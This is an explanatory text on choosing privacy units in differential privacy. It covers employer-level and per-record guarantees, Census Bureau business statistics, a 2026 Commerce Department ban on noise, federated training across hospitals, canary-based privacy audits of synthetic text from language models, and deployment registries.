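Hiding an employer's presence can require noise far larger than the counts being published. Suppose an agency publishes the number of jobs in each town at ε = 1, and the largest employer it allows for has 10,000 staff. The sensitivity is then 10,000, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 14,000. Because sensitivity depends on what the data could contain, the agency adds noise of the same scale to the count for a town with 400 jobs.

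The agency could count at most 100 jobs per employer, which would reduce the standard deviation to 141. But a town with a 10,000-person factory and 3,000 jobs at small businesses would appear to have only 3,100 jobs. *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (Seeman, Sexton and Pujol, 2023) tested caps of 1,000, 300 and 100 employees, with similar caps on payroll. It used artificial data modelled on County Business Patterns, the Census Bureau's annual tables of establishments, jobs and payroll by area and industry. None of the caps came close to giving reasonable errors for jobs or payroll, even though the test left out groups of fewer than 100 establishments.

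### Hiding size within a range

Publishers can get more accurate results if they hide an employer's exact size but not its presence. In 2017, Haney and others proposed definitions of this kind for US employer–employee statistics, which link workers to their workplaces. According to Webb and colleagues, these definitions limit how precisely, in relative terms, an attacker can estimate an employer's confidential totals.

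A simple version treats two datasets as neighbours if one employer's size changes from x to y and

|ln x − ln y| ≤ γ.

With γ = 0.1, the two sizes differ by about 10%. Such a change alters the logarithm of a town's total by at most 0.1, so the agency can add Laplace noise with scale 0.1/ε to the logarithm and then convert back. At ε = 1, the published total is typically wrong by about 14%, whether the town has one huge factory or 10,000 tiny shops. For the shops, most of that noise is unnecessary, because a 10% change in one shop barely affects the total. As an alternative, Haney and others also used smooth sensitivity, which adjusts the noise to the data without revealing too much about them.

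Webb and colleagues object to protecting every employer to within the same percentage. For a shop with three employees, a 10% range contains no other whole number, while Disneyland already publishes its employee count more precisely than that. They recommend replacing the logarithm with the square root, so that neighbours satisfy |√x − √y| ≤ γ. The table compares the ranges.

| True number of employees | Logarithm, γ = 0.1 | Square root, γ = 0.5 |
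|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 to 3.3 | 1.5 to 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 9,048 to 11,052 | 9,900 to 10,100 |
| 36,000 | 32,574 to 39,786 | 35,811 to 36,190 |

The square root has a practical justification. An attacker who surveyed local residents about where they work could estimate an employer's size with an error that grows with the square root of that size. Published statistics that are no more precise than this save the attacker little effort.

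Their definition uses a parameter μ in place of ε. Telling apart two sizes in the same range must be at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. At μ = 1, an attacker who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate can detect the difference at most 26% of the time.

To achieve this with γ = 0.5, an agency can add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the square root of a total, then square the result. The error is about 100 for a total of 10,000 jobs and about 1,000, or 0.1%, for a total of a million. The exact size of the error depends on the confidential total, so the agency cannot publish it. Webb and colleagues add a second method for further statistics, with an error that is safe to publish.

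These definitions do little to hide whether an organisation is in the data. A 10,000-person employer is 200 steps of 0.5 away from zero on the square-root scale, so the limit on detecting it is μ = 200, which is no protection. Even for the three-person shop, the limit is μ = 4, and an attacker with a 5% false-alarm rate could detect the shop 99% of the time.

### Per-record DP

Seeman and colleagues keep presence as the thing to hide but give large employers a weaker guarantee. Their definition, per-record zCDP, replaces the single parameter ρ with a policy function P. Adding or removing a record r may change the output distribution by a Rényi divergence of order α of at most

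α · P(r), for every α above 1.

The agency publishes the function but not its value for any real employer, because that value would reveal the employer's size. An employer can work out its own guarantee from the function because it knows its own data. Ding and colleagues' hybrid definition also varies protection between records, but under that definition the limits are public.

To apply the definition, the agency splits each large record into smaller pieces and protects each piece with ordinary zCDP. By group privacy, an employer whose record becomes |A(r)| pieces has

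P(r) = ρ · |A(r)|².

Splitting discards no jobs, so unlike a cap, it does not bias the totals. Finley and colleagues give an example with six employers and pieces of at most ten employees, where Gaussian noise with a variance of 50 gives ρ = 1 for each piece.

| Employees | Pieces | Privacy loss P(r) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 |
| 30 | 3 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

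The six employers have 10,070 employees in total, and the noise added to that total has a standard deviation of only 7. Ordinary zCDP would need a standard deviation of about 7,070 to give the largest employer ρ = 1. At 7, that employer's privacy loss is about a million, which is no protection at all. Anyone who saw the total and knew only that the other five employers were small could work out the largest employer's size to within about 1%.

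If a record has several amounts, the agency must split it into enough pieces to bring every amount within its limit. If the limits are 50 employees and $5 million of payroll, an establishment with 50 employees and a $15 million payroll becomes three pieces, so its privacy loss is 9ρ. When publishing the number of establishments, the agency can avoid this increase by counting each one once, before splitting.

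The choice between establishments and whole companies also matters. A chain of 100 small shops has 100 records, and if none needs splitting, the bound for the whole company is 10,000ρ, the same as for a single site split into 100 pieces. Seeman and colleagues found little difference between establishments and companies in their artificial data, but only because most companies there had one establishment.

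In a simulation with extremely uneven values, splitting had a median error of 10%, and fewer than 1% of records had a privacy loss above 1. On the artificial business data, splitting also gave far smaller errors than caps, although errors grew for narrower industries. For most establishments, the actual privacy loss was well below P(r).

Finley and colleagues, a team from the Census Bureau, the privacy company Tumult Labs and the MITRE research organisation, tried to reduce the loss for the largest employers with methods in which it can grow as slowly as the logarithm of an employer's influence. One approach adds noise to a transformed total. In the six-employer example, the agency could add 100 to the total, take the logarithm and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.067. A ten-person employer would still have a loss of 1, but the largest employer's would fall from a million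 to about 2,300. The error would rise from 7 jobs to nearly 700. A loss of 2,300 is still far too large to hide the largest employer's presence, but the published total would no longer reveal its size to within a few people.

Webb and colleagues think it is hard to justify a policy that openly gives some businesses strictly weaker guarantees than others. Their own definition gives every business the same μ, but large employers still get less protection relative to their size. The protected range is about 1% of Disneyland's size, compared with 115% of the three-person shop's.

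### County Business Patterns

The Census Bureau planned to use per-record DP for County Business Patterns, whose tables already contained a simpler kind of noise. According to the bureau's *County Business Patterns Methodology*, since the 2007 data it has multiplied each establishment's payroll and employment by a random factor before calculating totals. A flag shows whether this changed a figure by less than 2%, by 2% to 5%, or by more. Since the 2017 data, the bureau has also left out any figure based on fewer than three establishments. This method has no formal privacy guarantee, and Webb and colleagues cite an evaluation that found it gives small groups too little protection and distorts large totals.

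In April 2023, the Census Bureau's *Differential Privacy Methodology for County Business Patterns Data* proposed per-record DP for the 2022 data and invited comments on demonstration tables. The bureau built those tables from artificial records based on figures it had already published.

Beckom, Sexton and Caruso (2023), in *New Formal Privacy Methods for Business Populations*, showed how the noise would affect annual payroll by county and industry. The error columns give the noise as a share of the median figure. The last column counts the establishments, out of 7.96 million, whose payroll is more than ten times the noise.

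| Standard deviation of noise | Error, 3 to 9 establishments | Error, 100 or more establishments | Establishments with little protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 8% | Under 1% | 982,779 |
| $1 million | 80% | 1% | 103,250 |
| $10 million | Over 100% | 9% | 5,651 |

No row both protects the largest establishments and gives useful figures for small groups. The team therefore set the privacy budget by accuracy, requiring an error of 10% or less in 95% of the figures that cover at least a certain number of establishments. The next table gives the resulting guarantee for an establishment too small to split, with ε calculated by the general conversion.

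| Fewest establishments in a figure | Total ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,997 | 24,000 |
| 10 | 67.8 | 134 |
| 25 | 12.1 | 40 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 9 |

Beckom and colleagues propose the target of 25. Even the smallest businesses would then have an ε of about 40, well above the values that Ponomareva and colleagues call reasonable, and larger businesses would have a much weaker guarantee.

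The team acknowledged that very large establishments would not be adequately protected. In its example, three establishments have 75, 150 and 30,000 employees, and the published total is 30,200, give or take 37. The noise is only about 0.1% of the largest establishment's employment. The bureau therefore proposed a second stage of noise proportional to the total, which widened the margin in the example to 4,688. This noise would fall from 24% for figures covering one establishment to none for those covering 25 or more. The second stage has no formal guarantee, so the largest employers would have depended mainly on a method outside DP.

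The bureau does not seem to have used per-record DP in its published tables. Its methodology page, which covers data up to 2023, still describes the random multipliers.

### Training a model across organisations

Hospitals or firms can train a shared model without pooling their raw data. The design is the same as Gboard's, with a hospital in place of each phone. Each hospital clips its update to length at most C, and the server adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to the sum. The guarantee therefore covers everything one hospital contributes.

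The difficulty is the small number of hospitals. Suppose 50 hospitals train a model for 100 rounds with a total ρ of 0.25. This requires σ to be about 14. After averaging, the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of 28% of C, the maximum length of a hospital's whole update. With 20,000 units, it would be 0.07% of C. A language model has millions of parameters, each with this much noise, so 50 hospitals are far too few to train one.

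In Chua and colleagues' experiments, a model learned little from about 184 books but considerably more from about 18,000 email senders. This also suggests that a publisher who wants to fine-tune a text generator should look for tens of thousands of units. Few collections of hospitals or firms are that large, so a simple statistic or a model with few parameters is more realistic.

A small number of units also makes δ harder to choose. The common formula 1/n^1.1 gives 0.014 for 50 hospitals, which would allow a procedure with a more than 1% chance of releasing each hospital's data in full. The hospitals should choose a much smaller δ, based on the harm a failure would cause.

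Hospital-level DP also protects patients, but sometimes with a larger ε. If neighbouring datasets can differ in any way in one hospital's data, the guarantee is ε for a patient treated at one hospital and 2ε for a patient treated at two. Under add-or-remove or zero-out, removing one patient counts as replacing the hospital's data, which takes two changes, so these limits double to 2ε and 4ε. The patient's actual privacy loss is probably much smaller, because one patient among thousands hardly changes a hospital's update.

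The hospitals could instead protect each patient, which requires much less noise because there are many more units. If each hospital treats its own patients as separate users at ε = 1, a patient treated at two hospitals has a total ε of 2. To avoid this, the hospitals could halve ε for each patient or link records across hospitals, which introduces errors and risks. Neither option hides an unusual infection rate at one hospital.

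Participants may also learn about one another. If each hospital adds an equal share of the noise, it can subtract its own share from the result. With 50 hospitals, this removes only 2% of the noise variance. With two, it removes half, which doubles ρ for the other hospital.

### The US ban on noise

On 4 June 2026, the US Commerce Department banned noise in statistics from two of its agencies, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), or DAO 216-26, makes coarsening (rounding figures, combining groups or publishing ranges) the preferred method and permits suppression (withholding figures) only as a last resort. The order's stated primary objective is to give the public "accurate and objective information". It says that it does not override any law, so the legal duty of confidentiality remains.

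The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (August 2026) explains that the ban also covers synthetic data and swapping values between records. The Economic Innovation Group's *a new threat to economic data* notes that the ban includes the random multipliers in County Business Patterns and other business series. DP requires randomness, so the order rules out a DP guarantee for any privacy unit in new official tables. Outside researchers who use the bureau's data can still add noise if they state that their views are their own.

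The Census Bureau defends the change by arguing that noise made its statistics less accurate and less trusted. Coarsening does have one clear advantage, because rounding a figure to the nearest thousand never changes it by more than 500, whereas noise occasionally produces a much larger error.

Critics reply that the order will reduce either privacy or the amount of useful data. Dwork (2026) says in *An American privacy emergency*, which other privacy researchers also signed, that the order returns the agencies to techniques from the early 1970s. The Association of Public Data Users (APDU, 2026) argues in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding. The association expects rural areas to lose the most, since agencies may have to combine small counties or withhold their figures.

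In the example of three establishments, rounding the total of 30,225 to the nearest thousand gives 30,000. A reader who knows that the two small employers have 225 staff between them can then work out that the largest has between 29,275 and 30,275, a much narrower range than under the proposed second stage of noise. Publishing "25,000 to 49,999" would hide the largest employer's size better but would be far less useful for tracking local jobs.

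Suppression can withhold a large share of a dataset's statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which the order does not cover, suppresses about 60% of the 3.6 million statistics in the QCEW. Webb and colleagues describe this protection as weak because it depends on attackers having no outside information. States can publish their own figures from the same data, and someone could combine these with the national tables to recover suppressed values.

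The order's effects on business data vary. The Census Bureau says that it already protects most of its economic indicators by suppression, so these will not change, and that the Quarterly Financial Report will return to suppression. Statistics that link employers and workers can keep their noise where agreements with the states require it, until those agreements change. The bureau was still exploring alternatives for County Business Patterns in August 2026. The order does not affect tables already published.

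At a conference that month, the bureau's leaders said they were not discontinuing any data products (Hart, *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, 2026). But Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that officials conceded some data would become impossible to publish. Both statements can be true if the bureau continues a product with less detail.

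The order was still in force on 4 September, when The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, wrote to the Commerce Secretary. The coalition objected to an indefinite delay in the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, a large household survey that businesses and local governments use for planning. The bureau expects the survey to comply fully with the order by 2029.

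## Comparing units for one dataset

A publisher can compare privacy units by working out what each would protect in the same release and how much accuracy would be lost. In an invented example, a company runs a health-advice chatbot for the staff of 400 firms and holds a million conversations from 50,000 people. It wants to publish the number of conversations about sleep problems, which is 20,000, and later release synthetic conversations for researchers.

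It could choose a unit in five steps:

1. Start with the user as the provisional unit.
2. Write each feared harm as two situations that an attacker wants to tell apart.
3. Count how many units separate the two situations. If it is one, they are neighbours and the stated ε covers the harm. If it is many users from one organisation, consider the organisation as the unit.
4. Check that the data contains an identifier for the unit.
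5. Check that there are enough units, by working out the noise and the data lost to capping.

The second and third steps apply the two-hypothesis test that Near and colleagues suggest. There is little other published guidance. Cummings and Sarathy (2024) write in *Centering Policy and Practice* that the field still needs guidance on turning a risk assessment into a choice of unit.

### Harms as pairs of situations

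Cummings and Sarathy advise starting with the attacks that worry the people involved, then checking whether DP addresses them. Suppose the company asks its users and client firms, and they raise four worries about the sleep figures. The last three columns show the highest possible ε for each harm if the company protects that column's unit at ε = 1. These values apply when δ is zero and neighbouring datasets can differ in any part of one unit's data.

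| What the attacker wants to know | What separates the two situations | Conversation | Person | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Ana ask about sleep the night before an accident? | 1 conversation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does Ben have chronic insomnia? | 12 conversations by Ben | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Does Cho's child have a sleep disorder? | 6 conversations by 3 relatives at 3 firms | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Are a haulage firm's drivers short of sleep? | 600 conversations by 150 drivers at 1 firm | 600 | 150 | 1 |

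The conversation-level guarantee fully covers only Ana's case. The person-level guarantee also covers Ben's, and it gives Cho's child some protection, since at ε = 3 a 1% suspicion can rise to at most 17%. Only the firm-level guarantee hides the drivers' lack of sleep. It protects Cho's child no more than the person-level guarantee does, because the three relatives work for different firms.

Some harms can occur whichever unit is chosen. Suppose the figures show that night-shift workers ask about sleep three times as often as other staff, and an insurer raises premiums for all night-shift workers. As in the earlier smoking example, this conclusion does not depend on any one person's data, and probably not on any one firm's. Cummings and Sarathy explain disputes over whether such harms violate privacy by distinguishing relative risk (how much a person's inclusion helps an attacker) from absolute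 risk (the attacker's overall chance of guessing correctly). DP limits only relative risk. They report a similar argument about whether using census statistics to guess someone's race from their surname violates that person's privacy.

If users fear this, the company should reconsider whether insurers should have the figures at all, because a larger unit or a smaller ε would not help much.

### Noise and lost data

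At ε = 1, the noise in the sleep count has a standard deviation of about 1.4 if the unit is a conversation. If the unit is a person and the company counts at most 10 conversations from each, the standard deviation is about 14. If the unit is a firm and the company counts at most 1,000 conversations from each, it is about 1,414, or 7% of the true count.

These figures exclude the conversations that the caps remove. Suppose 200 people each had 25 conversations about sleep and nobody else had more than 10. Suppose also that one firm accounts for 3,000 of the conversations and no other firm for more than 1,000. The typical error is again the root-mean-square error.

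| Unit | Cap | Standard deviation of noise | Conversations dropped | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 1 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Person | 10 | 14 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Person | 30 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| Firm | 1,000 | 1,414 | 2,000 | 2,450 |

With a cap of 10, the person-level count is less accurate than the firm-level count, even though it has a hundredth of the noise. Raising the cap to 30 reduces its typical error to 0.2% of the count. If the company used the data to choose 30, that choice would use part of its ε.

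Even with the best cap for firms in this example, 1,000, the error is about 12%. That might be acceptable for one headline figure. If the company divided the count among 20 industries, the average industry would have 1,000 conversations and noise of 1,414, so the firm-level figures would be useless. The person-level figures, with noise of 42, would still be good.

Producing synthetic text means discarding more data, because the cap applies to conversations on every subject. A cap of ten conversations per person would leave at most 500,000 from 50,000 people, so the company would discard at least half of its data. A cap of 1,000 per firm would leave at most 400,000, so the company would discard at least 60%.

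Ponomareva and colleagues likewise say that DP fine-tuning typically takes at least tens of thousands of units, so the company has enough people but far too few firms. With firm-level privacy, it could publish a count but not train a useful text generator. Earlier results for unequal firms suggest that even the count would need care.

The company also needs identifiers to group conversations by person or firm. Suppose each conversation carries a staff account number and the employer's contract number. If the company had deleted the account numbers, it could still group conversations by contract and protect each firm, which would also protect the people in it. If it had deleted both, it could protect only single conversations.

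### Why ε needs a unit

Suppose the company counts at most 10 conversations about sleep per person and adds Laplace noise with scale 10 to the total. The published total has an ε of 0.1 for one conversation, 1 for one person, and 100 for a firm with 1,000 of the counted conversations. A reader who saw only "ε = 0.1" in one report and "ε = 1" in another might think the first release was safer, even though both values describe the same release.

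Ponomareva and colleagues say that guarantees for different units are generally not comparable, and urge similar care when comparing guarantees that use different adjacency rules. A fair comparison requires calculating ε for the same harm in both releases.

The same problem affects published advice about good values of ε. Ponomareva and colleagues set out three tiers:

| ε | Formal protection | Their comments |
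|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | Strong | Synthetic data often has very low quality and may be useless |
| Above 1 and at most 10 | Reasonable | Widely used; they strongly encourage audits and cleaning of the training data |
| Above 10 | Weak to none | The guarantee alone is "vacuous"; audits and cleaning are essential |

The tiers assume add-or-remove or zero-out adjacency, and that the unit is either a user or a record where each user supplies at most one. A conversation-level ε of 1 does not belong in the top tier for this dataset, because the average person has 20 conversations. Group privacy gives that person an ε of up to 20, which is in the bottom tier.

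Ponomareva and colleagues advise choosing the strictest achievable tier. They think that statistics-based methods for tables and DP training of small language models can reach the two strictest tiers with useful results, but that training large models on text or images cannot yet do so. The middle tier partly reflects what publishers currently achieve, and its highest values are hard to defend as a strict limit on harm.

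### A user-level ε of 8 or an example-level ε of 1

Suppose the company has two text generators, one with ε = 8 per person and the other with ε = 1 per conversation. If nothing more is known about how they work, the second generator's proven limit on ε for each person equals their number of conversations, so it is 1 for someone with one conversation and 20 for someone with 20. The two guarantees are equal at eight conversations, and the first generator's is stronger for anyone with more than that.

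The difference can be large for light users. For someone with three conversations, an attacker's suspicion could rise from 1% to 17% under the second guarantee and to 97% under the first. For someone with 20 conversations, the first guarantee is stronger, but its ε of 8 still gives little formal protection.

The company can compare the two units more exactly for a published count. Protecting each conversation at ε = 1 requires noise with scale 1. Protecting each person at ε = 8, with a cap of 10 conversations each, requires noise with scale 10/8, or 1.25. One conversation then has an ε of 0.8, and nobody's total ε exceeds 8, so the user-level count protects everyone better than the example-level count. With a cap of 5, the scale would be 0.625 and one conversation would have an ε of 1.6, so people with a single conversation would have weaker protection than under the example-level count.

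Model training may not offer the same benefit. DP-SGD-ULS gives light and heavy users similar influence, so the ε for someone's only conversation can be the full 8.

For this chatbot, the user-level generator is the better starting point, because users with long-term illnesses tend to mention them in many conversations. The company should still try to reduce ε, perhaps by using a smaller model. It has no reason to accept an ε of 8 for the sleep count, where a user-level ε of 1 reduces accuracy by only 0.2%.

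### Testing a unit with an audit

A privacy audit can show whether a weak guarantee, or a unit that is too small, leaves a problem an attacker could exploit. In the usual method, described by Ponomareva and colleagues, the publisher plants invented records, called canaries, in the training data and holds out a similar set for comparison. After generating the synthetic data, the publisher runs an attack to try to tell the two sets apart.

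One recommendation is to report how many planted records an attack detects when it wrongly flags only 1% of the others. Average accuracy can hide the worst cases, since an attack that usually fails may still identify a few people with near certainty.

To test protection for a whole person, the publisher repeats each canary as often as one person's secret might appear. With a cap of 10 conversations per person, that means at least 10 copies. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest using four times the cap, or 40 copies, to represent a secret shared by a small group. An audit can therefore measure risks that the stated privacy unit doesn't cover. If the company trained a generator with conversation-level DP, it could plant some canaries once and others 10 times, then compare the detection rates. To imitate the tired drivers, it could spread 600 conversations about one invented firm across 150 invented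 accounts.

The number of copies can decide the result. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on the Enron emails without DP. They planted 3,000 invented emails (canaries), held out another 3,000 and generated 100,000 synthetic emails. They then trained a second model on the synthetic emails alone and measured how much more probable each canary had become. This test can detect faint traces of a canary spread across the synthetic emails, even if none of them resembles it.

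With 10 copies of each canary, the best attack detected 33% of the planted emails at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 2.8% with three copies. An older attack based on pairs of adjacent tokens detected less than 2% in both cases. An auditor who planted only three copies might have concluded that the data was fairly safe, although someone whose secret appeared in ten emails could have been at serious risk.

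These experiments used identical copies, but a real person's conversations would vary more. At 10 copies, the canaries made up 6.4% of the training data. The experiments also did not test for the user inference attacks described earlier, which can exploit someone's writing style without any repeated secret.

*The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) measured how much safer it is to release synthetic text than the model that wrote it. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an openly available language model, on film reviews and news articles, again without formal DP in the main experiments. When each canary appeared 12 times, an attacker with only the synthetic text reached an AUROC of up to 74% for reviews and 68% for articles. An attacker who could query the model had an almost perfect score.

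A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often to be as exposed through the model's output as through the model itself. Releasing only the output therefore helps a great deal, but a person with many similar records can lose much of that benefit. Strings of very unlikely words, which work well for auditing a model, worked badly for auditing its output, because the model memorised them but rarely reproduced any trace of them in ordinary text.

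### An audit of user-level DP

Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026), in *Canaries in the Bank*, audited private evolution, a system with a user-level guarantee. It starts with thousands of texts written by a public model. Users' devices vote for the texts most similar to their own records. A server adds noise to the votes to hide each user's whole contribution, then uses the winning texts to generate the next set.

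The Meta researchers used Yelp reviews and tweets from people with up to 64 records each. They replaced 64 of the 8,192 candidate texts with probes designed to attract votes from one known test user, then tried to tell from the noisy vote totals whether that user had taken part. The proven guarantee for one round of voting was ε = 1.695 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The table gives the highest lower bound on ε from each type of attack.

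| Attack | Yelp reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| No probes | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probes that paraphrase a real user's texts | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Probes for an invented user with random strings | 1.11 | 1.09 |

The measured ε varied by a factor of four, although the system and its noise stayed the same. A publisher who ran only the first attack might think the guarantee was far too cautious. The random strings show that some possible users are much easier to detect than a typical reviewer. A real person who writes in a rare language or pastes in long codes might also be easier to detect, although the researchers did not test this.

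The paraphrase results still suggest that a user with typical reviews is harder to detect than the worst case allows. The audit does not measure how well the system protects a firm, because each test concerned only one user.

### Auditing without planted records

Some publishers cannot add invented records to their data. In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) instead divide the real data at random, generate synthetic data from one part and keep the other as a control group. They then check whether rare details, such as a phone number that belongs to only one person, also appear in the synthetic data.

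The control group is necessary because a generator can produce a real person's details by chance. In one financial dataset, 271 of 763 apparent leaks of personal information were such coincidences. Counting matches alone would have made the release look much more dangerous than it was.

If p is the chance that a person's data goes into the training group, and the generator satisfies ε-DP, the expected share of matches from that group is at most

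p / (p + (1 − p) · e^−ε).

With equal groups and ε = 1, the limit is 73%. A share well above that, after allowing for chance, is evidence that the guarantee fails.

An audit has to split the data by the unit being tested. To audit protection for people, the chatbot company would put all of a person's conversations in the same group. To look for leaks about firms, it could assign whole firms to groups, even if the formal guarantee covered only people. With about 200 firms in each group, however, it could easily miss a leak that affected only a few of them.

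### Why a failed attack is not a guarantee

Ignoring δ, the true ε is the largest value of

ln ( Pr[s(M(D′)) ≥ τ] / Pr[s(M(D)) ≥ τ] )

over every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′, every way s of scoring the output, and every threshold τ. An audit tries a few datasets and a few scores, so it can establish only that ε is at least as large as the value it finds. Another attack may find a larger one.

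A low measured value can mislead, as Mitchell and colleagues' results show. They detected 2.8% of canaries at a 1% false-alarm rate, which corresponds to an ε of at least ln 2.8, or about 1, before allowing for sampling error. With 10 copies, the same calculation gives about 3.5. Yet the training had no DP guarantee. They also trained a smaller model with so little noise that its formal guarantee was practically meaningless. Their new canaries revealed substantial leakage, while every older type of canary stayed below their threshold for concern. They call a low measured leakage "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for privacy.

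The chatbot company should therefore use an audit to reject or improve a release, never to lower the stated ε. If a conversation-level generator reveals canaries that appear 10 times in the training data, the company should switch to person-level protection. If several strong attacks fail against a person-level generator at ε = 8, the company has a better reason to release its output, but the guarantee is still ε = 8. The 400 firms are too few to train a useful generator with firm-level protection, so if the person-level generator reveals the invented haulage firm, the company can remove firms' names and other identifying details and test again, or withhold the text.

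## What to publish with the data

Almost every release involves compromises, such as protecting devices instead of people or dropping records above a cap. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend that publishers document them all and release the documentation with the data. A dataset often reaches people who never saw the original announcement, so the documentation should accompany every copy. Ponomareva and colleagues also call for tracking how people use DP synthetic data.

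If the publisher doesn't state the privacy unit, readers may assume a stronger guarantee than the publisher proved, especially when a company uses the term "user-level". *We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu and colleagues, 2025) quotes an interview with a privacy engineer who thought that requiring companies to state the unit would push them to admit, "We do user-level DP, but what we actually mean is device-level DP".

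Khavkin and Toch, who mistook Gboard's participation timer for part of its privacy unit in their survey of published DP settings, themselves use "user-level" loosely. They classify Gboard's guarantee as user-level, then explain that it covers all the data from one device. They also apply the term to figures from Recurve, an energy company whose unit is one electricity meter for one day. A meter usually serves a whole household, and a day is a small part of its record.

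Poor documentation can also make a guarantee look weaker than it is. Dibia and colleagues say this happened with the Google location release, when other researchers misread its privacy unit.

### What publishers disclose now

Khavkin and Toch reviewed 140 sources. Of these, 42 describe real deployments, 32 by companies and 10 by governments or non-profit organisations. The others are academic applications and background papers. Publishers had no standard vocabulary for privacy units, so the researchers had to infer some of them from the text.

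Their main table covers about 40 deployments and gives no privacy unit for six of them:

| Deployment | ε in the survey |
|---|---|
| Apple, choice of photos for the Memories feature | 1 |
| Spectus, evacuation rates during Hurricane Irma | 10 |
| Google, text selection on Android | None |
| LinkedIn, statistics on single posts | None |
| Mozilla, Firefox usage data | None |
| Uber, internal data analysis | Varies by query |

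All six are from companies, but some government disclosures are also incomplete. The survey mentions US tax-agency figures on graduates' incomes for which the details of the DP method are not public. The table probably makes publishers look more open than they are, because Khavkin and Toch excluded 34 sources whose descriptions of DP applications were inconclusive or insufficient.

The survey sometimes recorded the wrong unit even when the publisher had disclosed it. It lists the unit of Facebook's URLs dataset as a user, but the unit is a single action, as Desfontaines correctly states. It also includes the Census Bureau's County Business Patterns at ε = 35.62, although the bureau had published only demonstration tables. Since specialists make these mistakes, ordinary readers have little chance of reconstructing a guarantee from scattered documents.

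Companies and governments tend to choose different units. Companies most often protect a user-day, while the Census Bureau's population statistics protect a person in a one-off release. This makes the median values of ε in Khavkin and Toch's survey, 2.7 for companies and 5.8 for governments and non-profits, hard to compare. They converted repeated releases to a daily ε where they could but left one-off releases unchanged. Someone who contributes data every day at ε = 2.7 has a total ε of up to 8.1 after three days, more than the median for governments and non-profits.

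The two groups also gave different reasons for their choice of ε.

| Main reason for the choice of ε | Companies | Governments and non-profits |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 8 | 2 |
| Tuning to balance privacy and accuracy | 9 | 0 |
| Accuracy or privacy target set in advance | 5 | 4 |
| Common practice elsewhere | 6 | 1 |
| Law, policy or ethics | 4 | 3 |

Governments more often started from a fixed target or a legal duty, although ten sources are too few for firm conclusions. Among companies, Microsoft has a clear internal rule that limits each user's ε to 4 over six months. This specifies a unit and a renewal period as well as a number. The survey has no similar table of reasons for choosing a unit.

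### What experts want on a label

Dibia and colleagues wanted to design a standard label for DP, like the nutrition label on food. Between May and August 2024 they interviewed 12 experts from 10 organisations, who had worked with DP for 7.5 years on average. They first asked each expert to list what the label should include, without suggesting any items. They then asked why each item mattered, what values were normal and who needed to know, and finally how the label should look. Two researchers coded the transcripts separately and reconciled their results.

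Eight experts said that stating the unit makes clear what the guarantee covers, and seven said people often overlook it. One called a guarantee "meaningless" if readers do not know whom it applies to. For the label, experts suggested a plain sentence saying what the publisher is protecting, near the top and next to ε.

They disagreed about which units are acceptable. Four favoured protecting a user or an individual, and one of them would also accept "a proxy for an individual", which could include a device. Two thought the choice should depend on the people affected. One suggested limits that cover between a day and a quarter of a year.

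They also disagreed about how much the public needs to know. Six thought the unit very important for a general audience, but two thought it too complex. Five said units are hard to interpret or compare, particularly in model training. They agreed less about ε, suggesting upper limits of 4, 10 and, for complex data, 20.

The experts' full list also includes the definition of neighbouring datasets, the period a guarantee covers, whether the privacy limit resets, the cap on each user's contributions and protection for natural groups. It omits the attribution rule and the ways an identifier can fail to match people, so a label could give the unit as "user" and still leave readers unsure who counts as one.

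The study shows what specialists consider important, but not whether a label would help anyone else. The researchers recruited the experts, all but one of whom worked in the United States, through professional contacts and a differential privacy mailing list. They also produced a prototype label using Wikimedia's published settings but did not test it.

### From an epsilon registry to a deployment registry

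A central public list would let readers compare releases without searching for each publisher's documents. *Differential Privacy in Practice* (Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan, 2019) proposed an "Epsilon Registry" where organisations could learn from one another's choices. Despite its name, the proposal covered more than ε. According to Dibia and colleagues, Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan had interviewed 11 people from seven organisations and asked in detail about both ε and the privacy unit.

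For several years, the closest substitutes for a registry of differential privacy deployments were informal lists such as the one Desfontaines maintains. According to *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025), the privacy start-up Oblivious began building a prototype in spring 2024 and later worked with OpenDP, an open-source software project led by a team at Harvard University. OpenDP now hosts the registry.

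*Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) introduces a more detailed set of fields, fills them in for 21 deployments and reports interviews with 16 practitioners about the result. The public registry had more than 30 entries by December 2025.

Dibia and colleagues complained that the registry sometimes recorded the unit under headings such as "scope" without clearly labelling it. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* describes a main table that now has a column for the unit and the privacy parameters. Selecting a row opens a "deployment card" with more details, based on the "model cards" that developers use to document machine-learning models.

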